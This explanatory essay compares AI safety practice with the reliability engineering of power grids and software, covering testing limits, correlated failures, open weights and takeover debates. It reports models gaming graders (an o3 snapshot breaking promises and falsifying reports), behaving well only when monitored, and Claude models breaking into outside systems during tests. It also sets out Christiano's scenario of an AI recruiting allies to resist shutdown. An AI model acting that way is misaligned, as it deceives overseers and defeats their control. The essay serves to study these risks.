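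Incident counts don't measure how often AI models fail. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled from about 100 million to 300 million. If every incident had involved ChatGPT, the number per user would have fallen by almost half. But the database also covers driverless cars, faked videos and much else, so nobody knows the right number to divide by. The count may also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI.

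Databases built from news stories omit failures that leave no public record. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August, so no such database could have included it during those seven months.

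## Where AI models differ from grids, networks and operating systems

AI companies have adopted many of the practices that operators of older systems use, but a practice that works on a power grid may depend on something that AI models lack. Critics of the comparison point out that people understand very little about a model's parts, that its test results can be misleading, and that recovering from a serious failure could be hard. Some of these differences are smaller than they first appear, because the older systems have milder forms of the same problems.

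### Parts without a specification

No one understands a whole grid, but engineers understand its pieces. They know the physics of power lines well enough to simulate the loss of a line that has never failed. A kernel developer who reads an unfamiliar function can usually work out what it is for and check whether the code does it. By contrast, the weights in a language model have no stated purpose. Training adjusted them all together until the outputs scored well, so a reviewer has no specification to compare them with.

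The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In old records, the prescription indicated which patients had sepsis, but on a ward it came too late for a prediction to help. Someone writing the tool's rules by hand would probably have noticed the mistake.

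*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations represent. In early 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the steps behind individual answers and found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. By 2026 developers were also using simpler tools to watch models during training, such as the *probe*, a formula that estimates from a model's internal signals whether the model is representing a particular idea.

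*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of Anthropic's results. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish tasks that were easy to cheat on from tasks where cheating was harder. When researchers altered the model's internal signal for the grader, its behaviour changed and its training score fell, so the signal helped cause the behaviour.

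By late 2026, researchers could often detect an idea in a model if they had decided to look for it, and could sometimes change its effect. They still could not list what a leading model might do in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a grid operator can simulate what the grid would do if it lost a line.

The lack of such a list matters more for the N-1 rule than for rollbacks and limits on incoming routes, which never needed one. AI developers can partly make up for it by rerunning a model with one detail of its situation changed, as Anthropic did after its models broke into outside systems.

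### Models that learn to please the grader

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence for a model than for a power transformer or a router. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied one way training could produce this behaviour.

Reinforcement learning, which taught GPT-4o to flatter its users, rewards a model for work that an automatic grader scores highly. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward. Researchers call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, both tendencies produce the same behaviour, so nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model has learned.

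The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They had a language model write thousands of fake memos, articles and style guides about a world in which the grader preferred one behavior and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently. The researchers used training instead of a simpler prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved preferences stated in a prompt or suspected a test.

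To check the method, the researchers first tried it on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, though it often failed for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job.

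| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot also responded more strongly to beliefs about the grader in a second task that tempted it to falsify reports. When the grader's preferences on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, later snapshots sided with the grader more often. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less, so the training seems to have strengthened the grader's influence in particular.

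Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two publicly available models with versions trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The o3 snapshots had no safety training, so these percentages do not describe any product. The increase during training was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why. But the result shows a serious problem with relying on tests. The late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who saw only those results would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

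Some ordinary machines have also behaved well only during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran, which researchers discovered by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed this deception, whereas a model can become reward-seeking without anyone intending it. Measuring real use helps in both cases, which favours staged releases because even the first users are real ones. This is only a partial safeguard for AI, because a model can respond to the company's live monitoring as it would to a grader and behave well only where it predicts that it is being monitored.

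### Why a million uses are not a million trials

Lightning that hits one power line usually doesn't affect a distant one. Copies of an AI model have the same learned weights, so if one copy handles a request badly, the others probably will too.

Suppose a model handles a million requests without failing, 1,000 of each of 1,000 kinds. If it either always or never fails on a given kind, those requests amount to only 1,000 independent trials. By the 3/*n* rule, testers can then be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three kinds in 1,000, whereas a million independent requests would put the limit at about three requests in a million. When results within a kind are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of requests of each kind and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the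 million requests count as about 9,900 independent ones.

One way to catch a model's errors is to have a different model check its work. Engineers tried something similar with conventional software, having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by a vote among the versions. This method depends on the versions not failing together for a shared reason. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

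Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, partly because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that some inputs are harder than others, so programs could fail together even if the teams had nothing in common. Suppose a model fails on one request in 1,000, and all its failures are among the hardest 1% of requests, where it fails one time in ten. If a second model has the same failure rates, and its failures within that 1% are unrelated to the first model's, both will fail on one request in 10,000. An engineer who assumed unrelated failures across all requests would expect one in a million.

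Even so, in this example the second model catches nine failures out of ten. Littlewood and Strigini also found that using different versions of a program makes a system more reliable, though much less than if the versions failed independently. AI companies may gain less if their models learn from much of the same public text.

Grids, networks and operating systems also have shared flaws. Billions of devices run the Linux kernel, CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed millions of computers, and similar settings made about 60 Virginia data-centre connections drop out together. Separate equipment often fails independently when the cause is wear or weather, but operators could never safely assume the same of design faults. AI models are an extreme case because nearly all their faults come from a common design, and one company's model may do very different jobs for millions of people at once.

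### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so harmful that a rate of one in a million is still too high. The usual requirement for a critical system in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

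Testing cannot show in advance that a system will fail less than once per billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident of that, which would take a single machine about 340,000 years.

Testing more machines at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Such systems are so expensive that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

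Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a tester starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of another 9,000. Claiming much higher reliability requires strong evidence from another source.

A developer's good record is only weak evidence that its next model will be safe. If a method has worked in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will work again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that has built ten safe models would therefore have about an 8% chance of failing with the next, even assuming that the new model resembles the old ones.

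Finding and fixing faults also brings smaller and smaller gains, because the common faults show up first. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

Popular AI models accumulate operating hours much faster than aircraft. A million copies running continuously would reach three billion hours in about four months. But the users would be the test subjects, all the copies would have the same flaws, and the company might replace the model before then. Someone would also have to recognise every failure, which is harder when the failure is bad advice than when it is a crashed computer.

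Littlewood and Strigini returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), about two decades after the first paper. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. The two researchers also explained that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system, correcting readers who thought they had set a numerical one. Engineers can say much more about a short program that shuts down a reactor than about a national air traffic network. If the evidence falls short, they can accept limited confidence openly, start with a less strict requirement, or leave the system switched off.

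Operators of grids, networks and operating systems expected failures and tried to keep them small and short, without ever proving that their systems would fail less than once in a billion hours. Developers can handle most of a chatbot's mistakes the same way. The argument about extreme reliability matters for AI only if some failures would be unacceptable even once.

### Published weights and lost rollbacks

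OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because it ran on the company's own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. Anyone can then copy the weights, train the model further to remove its safeguards, and run it where no company is monitoring. If researchers later find that the model can help someone build a weapon, the developer cannot recall the copies people already have, even if it publishes a safer version.

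Theft would have the same effect. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training models from human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, thinks AI companies' security is too weak for very powerful models. He told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that if a company held such a model back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the model or the techniques for building it would leak or be stolen.

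Linux developers cannot recall old kernels, just as AI developers cannot recall published model weights, and some devices run versions with known security holes for years. But the owner of an outdated phone benefits from an update, while a criminal has reason to keep a model without safeguards. Openness also has benefits, as Linux developers know well, because outsiders can find faults that the makers missed. Højmark and colleagues used a model with published weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to check that their method worked.

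In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They conclude that society needs protection beyond making models behave well and restricting access to them. For example, a company could repair the software an attacker would target, which helps no matter which model the attacker uses.

### Learning from failures when models change within months

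Airlines and power companies learned from decades of failures that were terrible for the people involved but left everyone else able to investigate and rebuild. They often learned slowly. Texas made advice about cold weather law only after ten years and a second disaster, whereas Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with a more capable successor within five months.

Engineers normally gain confidence in a new design by keeping it close to a proven one. AI developers cannot rely on this as much, because they have no complete list of how a new model differs from the last. Christiano expects the problem to get much worse. He described a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to being "superhuman" in a few months (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In that scenario, a model would no longer matter by the time a year-long investigation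 of it was finished.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that new capabilities change society only when people and organisations adopt them, which happens at a human pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that safety concerns slow the spread of models that are hard to understand, particularly where mistakes can kill people. If this is right, operators should have time to learn from small failures before they trust a model with larger tasks.

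The evidence on adoption is mixed. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. Some failures also happen before adoption. During tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, in some cases before the models were released.

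Rapid change weakens standards, independent investigations and audits more than some other practices, because they take months or years and depend on the next system being similar to the last. Companies can still stop a release within minutes or roll back a hosted model within a day.

### Would the older practices be enough?

Kapoor and colleagues come closest to endorsing them. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) is only one part. They think resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover, is the most neglected part and "must become central". They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They are also testing whether AI can automate AI research, because the results could give early warning of much faster progress. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.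 Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

Researchers in system safety put more weight on how people use a model. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which builds on Leveson's work, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on its users, the people it affects and the institutions around it. Someone applying this view would first identify the harm to prevent, then ask which person, machine or rule should prevent it at each level. The sepsis case supports this approach, because hospitals could have compared the tool's warnings with their own patients' results without understanding the model.

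Others apply Perrow's theory of normal accidents and are less hopeful. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in 2018 that many uses of AI are prone to such accidents. In a 2016 report on autonomous weapons, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that testing and good design could make accidents rarer but could not rule them out. He warned that a flaw shared by every weapon of one type could make many of them attack their own side at once. In this view, adding safeguards is not enough, and some uses may be too dangerous to permit. Perrow reached that conclusion about nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

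Christiano worries most about a failure that leaves nobody able to apply the lessons. When he joined OpenAI's board, he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He told Patel that the risk of AI taking over within a year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw roughly a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, companies would build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) within that year. These figures are one expert's judgements, not measured frequencies. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) goes further, presenting the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would be expected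 to cause human extinction.

These groups differ partly in their values, such as how much benefit they would give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. They also disagree about facts, including whether smaller failures that people recognise and act on will come before serious ones. Kapoor and colleagues' approach works best if they do. Christiano thinks the warnings have already begun, and said recent events were roughly what he would expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". The break-ins of 2026 are consistent with both views. Companies found them and repaired the causes, as a resilient industry should, but some had gone unnoticed for months.

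Researchers also disagree about how quickly a more capable model could gain power in the world. Kapoor and colleagues call it technological determinism to believe that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. Christiano believes that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could develop abilities that people would have little chance of matching or controlling. Evidence about today's models is only partly relevant, because the dispute is about models that do not yet exist.

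People might also be unable to stop an AI model that was working against them, whereas a failing power line or a faulty kernel does not resist being disconnected or removed. Christiano suggests that a capable AI system could recruit human allies, exploit disagreements between governments and companies, and create confusion about who was causing the trouble. A rollback could then fail even if the old version were ready, because the people in charge might not agree to use it. Under Dobbe's approach, this would be a reason to decide beforehand who has the authority to shut a model down, but someone would still have to notice the danger, and the switch would have to work.

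Because of his doubts about that switch, Christiano recommended slowing down until developers and governments could reliably slow down later. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said in Toronto. He wanted to postpone larger and smarter models while the safeguards improved, not abandon AI. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself.
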